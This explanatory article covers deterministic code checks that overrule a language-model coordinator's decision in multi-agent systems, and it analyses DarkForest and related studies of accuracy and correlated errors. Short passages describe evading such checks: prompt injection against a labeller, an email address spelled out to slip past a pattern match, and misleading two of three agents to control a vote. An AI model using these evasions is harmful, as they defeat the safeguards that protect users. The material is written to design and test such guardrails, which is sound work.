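# Fixed rules that overrule a language-model coordinator's final decision

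## What it means for a rule to have the last word

Many AI systems let a language model make a final decision, such as which answer to give a user, whether a message breaks a policy or whether a payment should go out. In some of these systems, a few lines of ordinary code then check that decision and change the outcome when the evidence against it is strong enough. Engineers built such systems in 2025 and 2026 for uses including question answering, payments, compliance, driving and medicine.

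Suppose the manager of a hall asks one of these systems how many people the fire certificate allows inside. Three language models read the certificate separately. Two answer 120 and one answers 180. A fourth model reads the three answers and chooses 180 because of the reasoning given for it. The code then counts two answers for 120 and one for 180, and returns 120.

The hall is an invented example, but models that make the final decision do behave this way. *DiscernBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in institutional settings, contains a routine case in which two of three specialist models recommended cooperating and the third raised a concern about oversight. The final model sided with the third and escalated. When the researchers replaced the final model with a strict majority vote, needless escalation generally fell, though the vote gave no result when the three specialists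 all disagreed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counted 1,379 recorded runs in which the supervising part of the system failed. In 219 of them, the last step gave a wrong answer even though the other models' outputs contained useful information. A majority vote would not have corrected all 219, because the category also includes formatting errors and the useful information may have come from a minority of the models.

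An *agent* is a language model with a task, and sometimes tools, inside a larger system. The *coordinator* is the language model that reads the agents' outputs, or the evidence itself, and makes the final decision. A *fixed check* is a rule in ordinary code that gives the same result for the same input and calls no model. A *judge model*, a language model that grades or approves another model's output, is therefore not a fixed check, however strict its instructions. An *override* is a change that a fixed check makes to the coordinator's decision.

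*Strong evidence* is evidence that passes a threshold set in advance, such as two agents out of three, a measured distance or a failed test. *DarkForest* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires enough supporting agents, enough weighted support and a large enough lead over the runner-up. Its weights come from *calibration*, which means estimating a source's reliability from past cases with known answers. Calling evidence "strong" therefore means only that it passed the threshold, and whether the threshold is sensible has to be measured separately.

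### After the decision and before its effect

The same rule could run before the model as an input filter, which can turn a request away, but there would be no decision yet for it to check. The hall manager's question is harmless, so any reasonable filter would let it through.

Another option is to tell the coordinator in its prompt to prefer the answer that most agents gave. The coordinator may comply, but nothing forces it to. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with executable rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) list policies that exist only as prompt text among their failure patterns. They argue that nobody can test such a policy or tell from an answer which sentence the model followed. On synthetic intake protocols, a model that applied all the rules by itself during the conversation decided 39 of 60 cases correctly when the protocol had 64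 questions, and 31 of 60 when it had 96. A design in which code held the rules and the model handled one step at a time was right in all 770 of its runs. These results are evidence against long rule lists in prompts, but weaker evidence about a single short instruction.

Constrained generation limits what the model can produce, for example to a whole number or to one item on a list. It guarantees only the form of the output, so a model limited to whole numbers could produce either 120 or 180. Handschuh and colleagues recommend the technique where designers know the permitted values beforehand, but they still check the output afterwards because that check does not depend on the software that serves the model.

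Only a check that runs after the coordinator decides, and before the decision takes effect, can compare the actual answer with the evidence against it. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a working code example from a maker of workflow software, a model labels pieces of user-submitted text as safe, needing review, or to be blocked. In the sample run, the model labels a friendly product comment safe, but a pattern match finds an email address in it and the code changes the label to block. Temporal chose this design partly to guard against prompt injection, which is text planted to steer a model. Text that gets the model to answer "safe" has no effect on the pattern match.

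An attacker can still get around the rule. An address with the "at" and the "dot" spelled out may not match the pattern. In the hall example, anyone who can mislead two of the three agents controls the rule's result.

### Four things an override can do

An override can replace the decision, refuse it, make it stricter or pass it to a person. In the lines below, `answer` is the coordinator's answer, `top` is the answer most agents gave, and `n` is the number of agents that gave it.

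```
replace:    if n >= 2 and answer != top:  answer = top
refuse:     if n >= 2 and answer != top:  answer = None
tighten:    if n >= 2 and answer > top:   answer = top
hand over:  if n >= 2 and answer != top:  hold(answer); ask_person(answer, top)
```

If the coordinator gives 180 and two agents give 120, the first and third lines both return 120. They differ if the coordinator gives 100, perhaps because the certificate mentions a blocked exit that the agents missed. The replacement rule raises the figure to 120, while the tightening rule leaves it at 100. Under the tightening rule, 120 is a *floor* on caution, which means the coordinator's final answer can be stricter but not looser. In this example, that floor is the maximum number of people allowed. Temporal's code also works this way, since its rules can only change a label to block.

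Whoever writes the rule needs something different for each of the four lines. Replacing an answer requires a better one, while refusing it, a *veto*, requires only a reason to distrust it. After a veto, though, the user gets nothing or the system has to try again. Handschuh and colleagues describe agents whose refused proposals go back to the model with the reason attached, up to a fixed number of steps, and note that the model may waste turns on proposals that the rules refuse again. Tightening an answer requires an agreed order from loose to strict, which the possible answers to a question like "who wrote this letter?" do not have. Passing the case on, a *handoff*, means that the system withholds the model's output and gives the case to a person. It usually comes with a *hold*, which stops the decision from taking effect until someone has looked at it. The value of a handoff depends on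 how well that person decides.

Whichever of these the code does, it should leave a record. Temporal's version writes the model's original label and reasoning into the overridden result. By contrast, Handschuh and colleagues describe a comparison system built for a hackathon, where code settled a judge model's "unclear" as yes or no by pattern matching, and recorded an unreachable model as "yes", before the system's own rules read the reply. The only record was a note in the reason text. They call this a "Silent Rule Override", and their objection holds even when the outcome is right, because nobody can tell the correction from the model's own verdict.

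### Fixes and breaks

An override that turns a wrong decision into a right one is a *fix*. An override that turns a right decision into a wrong one is a *break*. Swapping one wrong answer for another changes nothing. So, counting both shares against all decisions:

change in accuracy = share of fixes − share of breaks

The same quantity has a second form, which is often more useful. Let *r* be the share of decisions on which the rule fires. Among those decisions, let *p* be how often the rule's answer is right and *q* how often the model's answer is right. Cases where both are right or both are wrong cancel out, which leaves:

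change in accuracy = *r* × (*p* − *q*)

An override therefore helps only if, among the cases where it fires, the rule's answer is right more often than the model's.

Suppose a coordinator alone gets 700 of 1,000 decisions with known answers right, and the rule overrules it on 100 of them. The rule corrects 50 wrong answers, replaces 20 right answers with wrong ones, and replaces 30 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 70% to 73% because the corrections add 5 percentage points and the new errors subtract 2. The rule is right on only half of the 100 decisions it overrules, but this is still an improvement because the coordinator was right on just 20 of them.

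Now put a better coordinator behind the same agents and the same rule.

| Out of 1,000 decisions | First coordinator | Better coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the check | 700 | 850 |
| Rule fires | 100 | 60 |
| Fixes | 50 | 15 |
| Breaks | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong either way | 30 | 15 |
| Right after the check | 730 | 835 |

The rule now results in 15 fewer right answers, though the rule itself hasn't changed. Its overall accuracy doesn't reveal this. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 decisions had strong evidence, and that the agents' favoured answer was right in 520 of those, or 87%. An engineer who compared that with the better coordinator's 85% would keep the rule. But the coordinator had already given the same answer in 505 of the 520, and it was right in 535 of the full 600, or 89%. The rule makes a difference only when it disagrees with the coordinator, and those cases change whenever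 the model does, so a rule that helped last year needs to be tested on them again after an upgrade.

Small tests mislead here, too. The first coordinator's 70 fixes and breaks included 30 more fixes than breaks. If the two were equally likely, chance would usually keep the difference below about 17, which is well below 30. In a test of 100 decisions, five fixes and two breaks would show the same gain of three percentage points, but luck could easily produce it.

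Vetoes and handoffs fit this arithmetic less neatly, because they never supply a right answer themselves. They stop wrong decisions but also some right ones, so their value depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose letting one bad payment through does as much harm as stopping 20 good ones. A rule that stops 5 bad payments and 90 good ones is then slightly better than no rule, because it prevents as much harm as stopping 100 good payments would cause. Rules that can only add caution often rest on a calculation of this kind.

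### Ancestry, and what "deterministic" promises

Control engineers developed this arrangement long before language models. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described Simplex, a design that let factories and defence systems try out new control software on running equipment, with monitoring and a trusted safety unit in case the new software misbehaved. They did not think it was enough to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, because every copy has the same design errors. The usual modern description, as in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), has an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The "shield" is a related design for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from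 rewards. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, placed the shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, used external critics as the safeguard for language models. The model drafts plans, and the critics, which are sound outside programs, test them. The correctness of the final plan depends on the critics, and whether a good plan turns up at all depends on the model. Models plan far better today than they did in that paper's tests, but it still makes sense to have the model draft plans and the critics test them.

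These older designs aimed for proof, which most checks on a language model's decision lack. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) uses sorting as an example. Suppose there is a fast sorting program that is unverified and a slow one, bubble sort, that is verified. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, bubble sort does the job. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a human did the sorting. The guarantee is possible because code can fully test whether the items are in order.

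There is no such test for the hall's capacity. Agreement between two of the three agents is evidence about the certificate, but the code can verify only the count. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for approving changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure, makes the same distinction in its comparison with Simplex and shields. Its gate enforces the approval procedure, but confidence that a change is sound remains a matter of probability and calibration.

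Engineers often call these rules "deterministic", meaning that the same votes and the same coordinator's answer always give the same result. That result can still be wrong. If the certificate really allows 180 and two agents misread it in the same way, the rule will overrule a correct coordinator every time it receives those votes. Such shared mistakes are a known hazard. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes agents with overlapping training that converge on one wrong answer while a minority has the right one. A fixed rule also does not make the whole system repeatable, since the agents may vote differently on a second run.

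Repeatability is still useful because it lets an engineer test a proposed rule before using it on live cases. The engineer can store a thousand old decisions with the agents' votes and the true answers, run the rule over them without calling a model, and count how many wrong decisions it corrects and how many correct ones it makes wrong.

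## A rule that restores the answer most agents supported

DarkForest, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, is a more elaborate version of the rule in the fire certificate example. Both have three agents, a coordinator and a fixed check. The earlier rule only counted votes, while DarkForest also uses each agent's past record and reported confidence, and how often the same group of agents has been right when it agreed.

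The check targets cases where at least one agent gives the right answer but the coordinator drops it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often right answers are lost between the agents and the final output in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. They had five agents answer 2,450 medical questions in three runs and compared several ways of turning the five answers into one. At least one agent's first answer was right about 13 to 14 percentage points more often than the final answer was.

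A rule like DarkForest's can recover only part of that loss. It helps when the right answer had the most support but the coordinator chose another. Ji and colleagues found a gap of this size both in designs where a judge model made the final choice and in plain majority voting, which loses a right answer only when another answer has at least as many supporters.

### From three replies to a score

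The agents work separately, so they can't copy each other's mistakes, though they can still make the same mistake independently. Ordinary code then parses each reply into a record of the extracted answer, a standard form of that answer, the agent's confidence (or a filled-in value if the agent gave none), whether the code could read the reply, and how clean the formatting was.

The standard form lets the code put "12" and "12.0" in one cluster. If the code fails to recognise that two answers are equal, it splits their support between two clusters. The rule therefore suits questions whose answers are easy to compare, such as numbers, multiple-choice letters and yes/no labels. It suits programming tasks less well, because two correct programs seldom match line by line.

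Each cluster then gets an evidence score. For a candidate answer *z*, the formula is:

s(z) = R_π × Σ α_i ρ_i δ_i (0.5 + c_i)

The sum runs over the agents *i* that gave the answer *z*. The symbols have these meanings:

- α_i is the agent's reliability, estimated from past questions with known answers.
- ρ_i is a formatting factor, which is 1 for a clean reply and lower for a malformed reply that the code could still read.
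- δ_i is an independence factor, which is 1 for an agent whose answer counts as separate evidence and lower for one that tends to repeat another agent's answers.
- c_i is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1. Because the formula adds 0.5, a fully confident agent counts three times as much as one with no confidence, and no agent drops out merely for being unsure.
- R_π is the reliability of the support pattern π, meaning the exact set of agents behind the answer. "A and B but not C" is one pattern and "C alone" is another.

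Suppose agents A and B answer 12 and agent C answers 15. Their formatting is clean and no independence penalties apply, so every ρ and δ is 1.

| Agent | Answer | Reliability α | Confidence c | α × (0.5 + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 1.12 |
| B | 12 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| C | 15 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.78 |

A and B together contribute 1.96. If their pattern reliability is 0.85, the score for 12 is 1.96 × 0.85 = 1.666. If the pattern reliability of C alone is 0.45, the score for 15 is 0.78 × 0.45 = 0.351.

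The formula counts agreement twice. Two agents contribute to the sum for the answer 12, which makes its score about 2.5 times that of 15. The pair also has a better record than C alone, which raises the ratio to about 4.7.

### From the score to the override

The code divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get shares that add up to 1, which Li and colleagues call beliefs. The belief in 12 is 1.666 / 2.017, or 0.83, and the belief in 15 is 0.17, so 12 leads by 0.65. C's confidence has little effect here, since the belief in 12 would still have been 0.80 if C had reported complete confidence.

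The coordinator receives the original question and a summary of the candidate answers, the agents behind each, their confidences, the beliefs and the lead. By default it doesn't see the agents' reasoning. Li and colleagues tested that choice on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The system answered 40.00% of the questions correctly with the summary alone, and adding short versions of the agents' reasoning didn't change that figure. When the coordinator saw the full replies, accuracy fell to 36.67%, and the system used about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question instead of 3,400. The accuracy figures are weak evidence, though, because the difference is between one and six questions. The percentages cannot come from all 198 questions in the evaluation set and fit only a sample of 30, 60 or another multiple of 30 up to 180.

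So the coordinator can see that two agents with good records support 12, and it may still answer 15. The fixed check, which Li and colleagues call a deterministic guardrail, then applies three tests to the agents' top answer:

```
trusted = supporters >= k and belief >= tau_p and lead >= tau_m
if trusted and coordinator_answer != top:
    answer = top
```

With *k* = 2, τ_p = 0.66 and τ_m = 0.25, the answer 12 passes all three tests, so the code returns 12. If it had failed any of them, the code would have returned the coordinator's answer, 15.

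The test on the number of supporters prevents a lone agent from overruling the coordinator. Beliefs are shares of the evidence the code could read, so if two replies were unreadable, the third agent's answer would have a belief of 1. The test also stops the rule from firing when three agents give three different answers.

The test on the lead has no effect at these settings. If the belief in one answer is at least 0.66, the belief in its closest rival is at most 0.34, so the lead is at least 0.32. An answer that passes the second test therefore always passes the third. The lead test matters only if an engineer sets τ_p lower.

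The three tests use only the agents' records, so the code could run them before it calls the coordinator. When all three pass, the final answer is always the agents' top answer, because the code replaces any other choice the coordinator makes. An engineer could skip the coordinator in those cases and get the same answers for less money. They would lose only the record of when the coordinator disagreed, which is useful for checking whether the rule still helps.

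### When the second vote adds little

Suppose B usually repeats A's answers. This could happen in practice, since two of the three agents that Li and colleagues used for mathematics were versions of the same model, Qwen2.5. Setting B's independence factor to 0.3 cuts its contribution from 0.84 to 0.252, which lowers the score for 12 to 1.166 and the belief in it to 0.77.

Suppose also that A and B have a worse record as a pair, with a pattern reliability of 0.6 instead of 0.85. The score for 12 becomes (1.12 + 0.252) × 0.6 = 0.823, and the belief falls to about 0.70. The rule still overrules the coordinator if τ_p is 0.66, but not if it is 0.80.

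The first test counts B as a full supporter, however low its independence factor is. Even if B contributed nothing to the score, the belief in 12 would be 0.657, just short of the threshold.

In this version of the example, the belief also differs from the probability that the answer is right. If a pattern reliability of 0.6 means that the pair's shared answer was right in 60% of past cases, a belief of 0.70 overstates the evidence. Li and colleagues call the beliefs only "posterior-like", meaning they resemble probabilities but do not come from a full statistical model of the agents. Halving the reliability of all three agents would leave every belief unchanged, because the code compares the answers only with each other. If all three agents agree, the belief is 1 even if they all have poor records, and the coordinator cannot overrule them.

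An answer also needs only about twice its rival's score to pass the threshold of 0.66, compared with four times the score at 0.80. If all agents and patterns had equal weights, two agents against one would produce a belief of 0.667, which is just enough to pass at 0.66.

### What the check added

Li and colleagues tested the whole system on six benchmarks and, on two of them, MATH and LegalBench, also measured the effect of removing the check. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and LegalBench covers legal reasoning tasks, most of which have yes/no answers. Each test used 500 questions and three agents, all small language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The agents for MATH were a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model. For LegalBench, they were the same general model, one trained for finance and one trained for law.

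They estimated the reliabilities from separate questions with known answers. Each of the six benchmarks had between 50 and 114 of these calibration questions, and MATH and LegalBench had 100 each.

| Version | MATH | LegalBench | Tokens per question (MATH / LegalBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, no check | 75.4% | 65.6% | 4,700 / 1,900 |
| Agents' top answer, no coordinator | 76.8% | 67.2% | 2,100 / 1,200 |
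| Coordinator and check | 76.8% | 68.0% | 4,700 / 1,900 |

Adding the check to the coordinator produced 7 more correct answers out of 500 on MATH and 12 more on LegalBench. The check used no extra tokens.

The second row compares the coordinator with the evidence it read. On MATH, always returning the answer with the highest belief worked as well as the full system and used less than half the tokens. The coordinator therefore added nothing there, which raises the question of whether such a system needs one. On LegalBench, however, the full system got 340 answers right, compared with 336 for the version without a coordinator.

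Those four answers must come from cases where the evidence failed the tests, since the two versions return the same answer whenever it passes. The check changes the answer only when the evidence passes and the coordinator disagrees. On LegalBench, then, the coordinator did slightly better than the top-belief answer where the evidence was weak and clearly worse where it was strong. A rule with a threshold can exploit that pattern, although a gain of four answers in 500 could easily be luck.

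Calibration improved accuracy on MATH more than the override did. When Li and colleagues gave every agent and pattern equal weight, the agents' top answer was right 71.2% of the time. Weighting the agents by their reliability raised that to 76.8%, a gain of 28 correct answers, four times as many as the override added. Pattern reliability and the other corrections added none. On LegalBench, the same steps raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.6% and then to 67.2%.

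The agents' individual scores may explain why weights help so much on MATH. Li and colleagues do not report these scores, but they took their 500 problems from *Graph-of-Agents* (Yun, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same three models individually. The general model got 69.0% right, the coding model 59.6% and the mathematics model 48.6%. When the three agents give three different answers, an equal vote must pick at random, while a weighted score usually favours the strongest agent. The fixed check does not apply in those cases because no answer has two supporters.

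These individual scores are only a rough guide to how the agents performed inside DarkForest, because results on these problems vary widely with the set-up. Yun and colleagues measured 71.6% for a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer, while Li and colleagues measured 51.6% for the same method.

### Changing the threshold

Li and colleagues also varied τ_p, the minimum belief an answer needs for the check to impose it. They kept τ_m at 0.25 for MATH and 0.20 for LegalBench. The counts below are their percentages applied to the 500 questions in each test.

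| Benchmark | τ_p | Accuracy | Overrides | "Wrong overrides" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.50 | 76.8% | 13.8% (69) | 3.2% (16) |
| MATH | 0.66 | 76.8% | 13.8% (69) | 3.2% (16) |
| MATH | 0.80 | 76.2% | 13.0% (65) | 3.0% (15) |
| LegalBench | 0.50 | 68.0% | 7.6% (38) | 2.4% (12) |
| LegalBench | 0.66 | 68.0% | 7.6% (38) | 2.4% (12) |
| LegalBench | 0.80 | 66.6% | 1.8% (9) | 0.4% (2) |

They conclude that the rule does not depend on a finely tuned threshold, since 0.50 and 0.66 give identical results. But with three agents and *k* = 2, the top answer has at most one rival, so a lead of 0.25 requires a belief of at least 0.625, and a lead of 0.20 requires at least 0.60. The rows marked 0.50 therefore test thresholds of 0.625 and 0.60 in practice, which makes the range compared much narrower than it appears. The identical results show only that no override had a belief between those thresholds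 and 0.66.

Raising the threshold to 0.80 is more informative. On LegalBench it stopped 29 of the 38 overrides and led to seven fewer correct answers. The overrides with beliefs between 0.66 and 0.80 therefore helped on balance, though some were mistakes. On MATH nearly all the overrides already had beliefs above 0.80, so the higher threshold stopped only four and led to three fewer correct answers.

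On both benchmarks, a stricter threshold reduced the number of bad overrides but made the system worse, because it removed even more good ones. An engineer who tried only to minimise bad overrides would have chosen the worse setting.

### How many right answers did it break?

The net gains don't show how many answers the check fixed and how many it broke. The "wrong overrides" in the table would show this if Li and colleagues had defined the term.

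A wrong override is probably a break, meaning that it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If so, the 16 breaks and net gain of 7 on MATH would mean 23 fixes, where a wrong answer became correct, and the other 30 overrides would have replaced one wrong answer with another. LegalBench would have 12 breaks, 24 fixes and only 2 overrides that made no difference. That small remainder makes sense because, when a question has only two possible answers, changing the answer must either fix it or break it.

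The term might instead cover every override that ended in a wrong answer. The other 53 of the 69 overrides on MATH would then have ended in a right answer. Since the net gain was only 7, the coordinator would already have been right in at least 30 of those 53, and the code would have replaced one right answer with another. This could happen if the code often failed to recognise two forms of the same answer, but it seems less likely.

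The first reading has a problem too. Raising the threshold on MATH stopped four overrides, one of them "wrong". If that one was a break, the change could have reduced the number of correct answers by at most two, but the reported number fell by three. A difference between runs might explain the one-answer discrepancy. Still, only the net gains of 7 and 12 are safe to rely on.

On MATH, the rule and the coordinator disagreed in 69 cases, and the rule's answer was right in 7 more of them than the coordinator's, a difference of 10 percentage points. On LegalBench, they disagreed in 38 cases, and the rule's answer was right in 12 more, a difference of 32 points. The rule changed fewer answers on LegalBench but gained much more per change on average.

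If "wrong overrides" are those that replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the rule was right in only 23 of its 69 overrides on MATH and the coordinator was right in 16, even though the belief was at least 0.80 in 65 of the 69. This doesn't necessarily mean that the beliefs were far too high across all 500 questions, because the questions on which the coordinator disagrees with the agents are probably harder than average.

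By the same reasoning, the gain on MATH could easily be luck. With 39 fixes and breaks in total, chance would usually produce a difference of up to about 12, and the observed difference was 7. The difference of 12 on LegalBench is at the edge of what chance would usually produce. Li and colleagues report a single run of each version.

### How far the result carries

The strongest practical argument for the check is that a team that already has three agents, calibrated weights and a coordinator can add it in a few lines of code, with no extra model calls. The calibrated weights take the most work to obtain. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a study of ways to combine several models' answers, describes accuracy estimates of this kind as very costly because they require known answers to many questions. It proposes using the correlations between the models' answers instead.

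All these estimates also rest on only a hundred known answers. Three agents can form seven support patterns, and some will be rare. Suppose A and B agreed against C on 10 calibration questions and were right on 6. The estimated pattern reliability would be 0.6, but a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8 could plausibly produce that result. The problem is worse on LegalBench, where Li and colleagues drew the 100 calibration questions from 154 tasks, or fewer than one question per task. An agent that is good at contract questions and poor at procedural ones gets a single reliability estimate for both.

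Li and colleagues report improvements of up to 30.7% over the strongest rival method, but that figure is a relative gain for the whole system. It comes from a test of 300 financial questions, in which DarkForest wrote a correct calculation for 34 and the best rival for 26. Li and colleagues did not measure how much the check contributed to this result.

The choice of baseline also matters. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited multi-agent studies and found that, of 123 comparisons in which several agents beat one model answering once, 53 showed no gain when the baseline could use repeated samples. Li and colleagues used a better baseline for DarkForest than many studies use, a majority vote over the same three agents' answers, which scored 71.8% on MATH. They did not test whether sampling the strongest agent several times, for the same number of tokens, would have done as well.

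The larger uncertainty is about newer models. *J-Comm* (2026), which studies how pairs of agents can exchange information, reports that pairs of the newer Qwen3-8B model scored between 84.2% and 95.2% on a 500-problem version of MATH, depending on how they exchanged information. Even pairs of Qwen3-4B, which is about half the size of DarkForest's agents, scored between 80.4% and 92.0%. All of these scores exceed DarkForest's 76.8%, and today's frontier models are much stronger still.

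Li and colleagues tried different coordinators on the financial questions, while keeping the agents' answers and the check the same. The default coordinator, the general Qwen2.5 model, produced correct final answers for 15.7% of the questions. The coding model reached 17.7% and the mathematics model 16.0%, while the finance and law models did worse than the default. But all five were small models of the same generation, so the comparison provides little evidence about how a coordinator much better than the agents it reads would perform.

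A modest improvement in the coordinator would have eliminated the check's gain on MATH. With the same agents, the check would have lowered accuracy if the coordinator had been right in eight more of the 69 cases where the check overruled it. On LegalBench, the coordinator would have had to be right in 13 more of 38 such cases. Better agents could offset a better coordinator by making the restored answers more accurate, so upgrading every model at once might make the check more or less useful.

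There is some evidence that a newer model can still fail to choose well-supported right answers. In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, rank sets of eight stored answers, and compared its first choice with a majority vote over the same sets. The model was right 69.0% of the time and the vote 63.8%, so a rule that always restored the majority's answer would have lowered accuracy. But on questions where more than 62.5% but not all of the stored answers were right, the model's choice was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the vote.

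A rule with a threshold is meant to override the model only in that second group and leave the rest to it. Ji and colleagues got their best results, about 70.9%, by combining the vote count and the model's ranking in one weighted score, so that neither could overrule the other outright. They did not test an override like DarkForest's, and Li and colleagues did not test a coordinator this recent.

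## When the agents agree and are wrong

The fire certificate rule and DarkForest both treat agreement among agents as evidence that an answer is correct. The most serious objection to overruling a coordinator on this basis is that language models learn from much of the same text, so several of them can share a misconception. The rule then overrules a coordinator that avoids it.

### What a shared misconception does to the odds

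Suppose three agents each get 70% of a set of ten-option questions right, and the rule restores any answer that at least two of them give. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong options, at least two agents are right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Each agent picks any particular wrong option with probability 0.3 / 9 = 1/30, so at least two pick the same wrong option with probability 9 × (3 × (1/30)² × (29/30) + (1/30)³) = 0.029. When at least two agents agree, their shared answer is therefore right with probability 0.784 / (0.784 + 0.029), or about 96%.

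Now suppose that on 15% of the questions a shared misconception leads all three agents to the same wrong answer. To stay at 70% overall, each agent must be right on 82.4% of the remaining questions. We still assume that their errors on those questions are independent.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| At least two agents agree on the right answer | 784 | 780 |
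| At least two agents agree on a wrong answer | 29 | 159 |
| No two agents agree | 187 | 61 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 96% | 83% |

The agents agree on the right answer almost as often as before, but they agree on a wrong one more than five times as often. An engineer who tested each agent separately could not tell the two situations apart, because the result would be 70% in both.

Suppose the coordinator is right on 90% of the questions where agents agree. The rule raises that to 96% if the agents' errors are independent, but lowers it to 83% with the misconception, which means about 65 fewer right answers per 1,000 questions. With the misconception, the rule helps only if the coordinator is right on less than 83% of the questions where agents agree.

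### How often models make the same mistake

The 15% is invented, but the overlap it produces is realistic. Researchers often measure overlap as the correlation between two models' errors. At 0 the models fail independently, and at 1 they always fail together. Any two agents in the misconception example have a correlation of 0.41. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

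A standard formula converts this correlation into a number of independent votes: *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation), where *k* is the number of models. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and three models with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7. The nine-model majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent models of the same quality. All nine gave the same label on 319 questions and were right on 290 of them (90.9%), whereas independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

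Some of these apparent errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since annotators disagreed on many of the questions in Kohli's sample. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of annotators chose the same label, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Correlated errors harm a rule like DarkForest's only if the models also give the same wrong answer, which they often do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

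Choosing agents from different companies helps only slightly. In Kohli's test, pairs of models from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, while other pairs averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

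A different model still adds more than a second answer from the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family did not make measurably more similar errors than other models did. Mistakes in the answer key can also make models seem to fail together, but removing the suspect questions changed the results little.

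Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a better guide than company names to which models will make the same mistakes. They compressed the text that 38 models wrote in response to open-ended prompts, and measured each pair's similarity by how much structure their text shared. Then they scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore halve the excess over chance, but it would not remove it.

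### Recovering a right minority

If the agents' shared mistake is visible in their reasoning, a system could read the reasoning instead of counting the answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* takes this approach to the problem, which Yang and colleagues call "confabulation consensus". Their system, AgentAuditor, splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean roughly the same thing, producing a tree in which shared reasoning forms a common path and each disagreement forms a fork. At each fork, an auditor model reads the steps leading up to it and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch.

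In one of their examples, the agents work out how many pizzas six friends need, given how many slices of each kind they eat. One agent added the cheese and pepperoni slices together, although the two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices. Another counted someone called Kate as a seventh person eating. The auditor rejected both of these branches at the step where each went wrong and kept the third agent's answer, six pizzas.

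Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on forks where one branch led to the known right answer and another to a wrong one. The majority was right in some forks and wrong in others, so the auditor could not succeed just by favouring or opposing the popular branch. The auditor is itself a model, so AgentAuditor is an alternative to a fixed check.

The table shows how often each method gave the right final answer on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AMC (competition problems). A "right minority" means the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right.

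| Method | GSM8K, right majority | GSM8K, right minority | AMC, right majority | AMC, right minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary judge model | 89.60% | 6.70% | 83.33% | 72.73% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.28% | 65.35% | 91.67% | 81.82% |

The AMC results for AgentAuditor match 11 of 12 and 9 of 11, so they probably rest on about a dozen questions each, and the GSM8K results are more informative. Right majorities are common, so losing 2.72% of them lowers accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points if voting is right 84% of the time. The right minority answers it recovered more than made up for this loss, and overall accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 3 to 5.5 points across four multi-agent systems. With the strongest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, voting already scored 92% to 94%, and the gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

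The ordinary judge model, which is closer to a typical coordinator, did badly on GSM8K. It seldom chose the correct answer when only a minority of agents had it, and it rejected the majority's answer in about a tenth of the cases where that answer was correct. A coordinator's disagreement with the majority is therefore weak evidence that the agents share a mistake, unless the coordinator has shown that it can find such mistakes.

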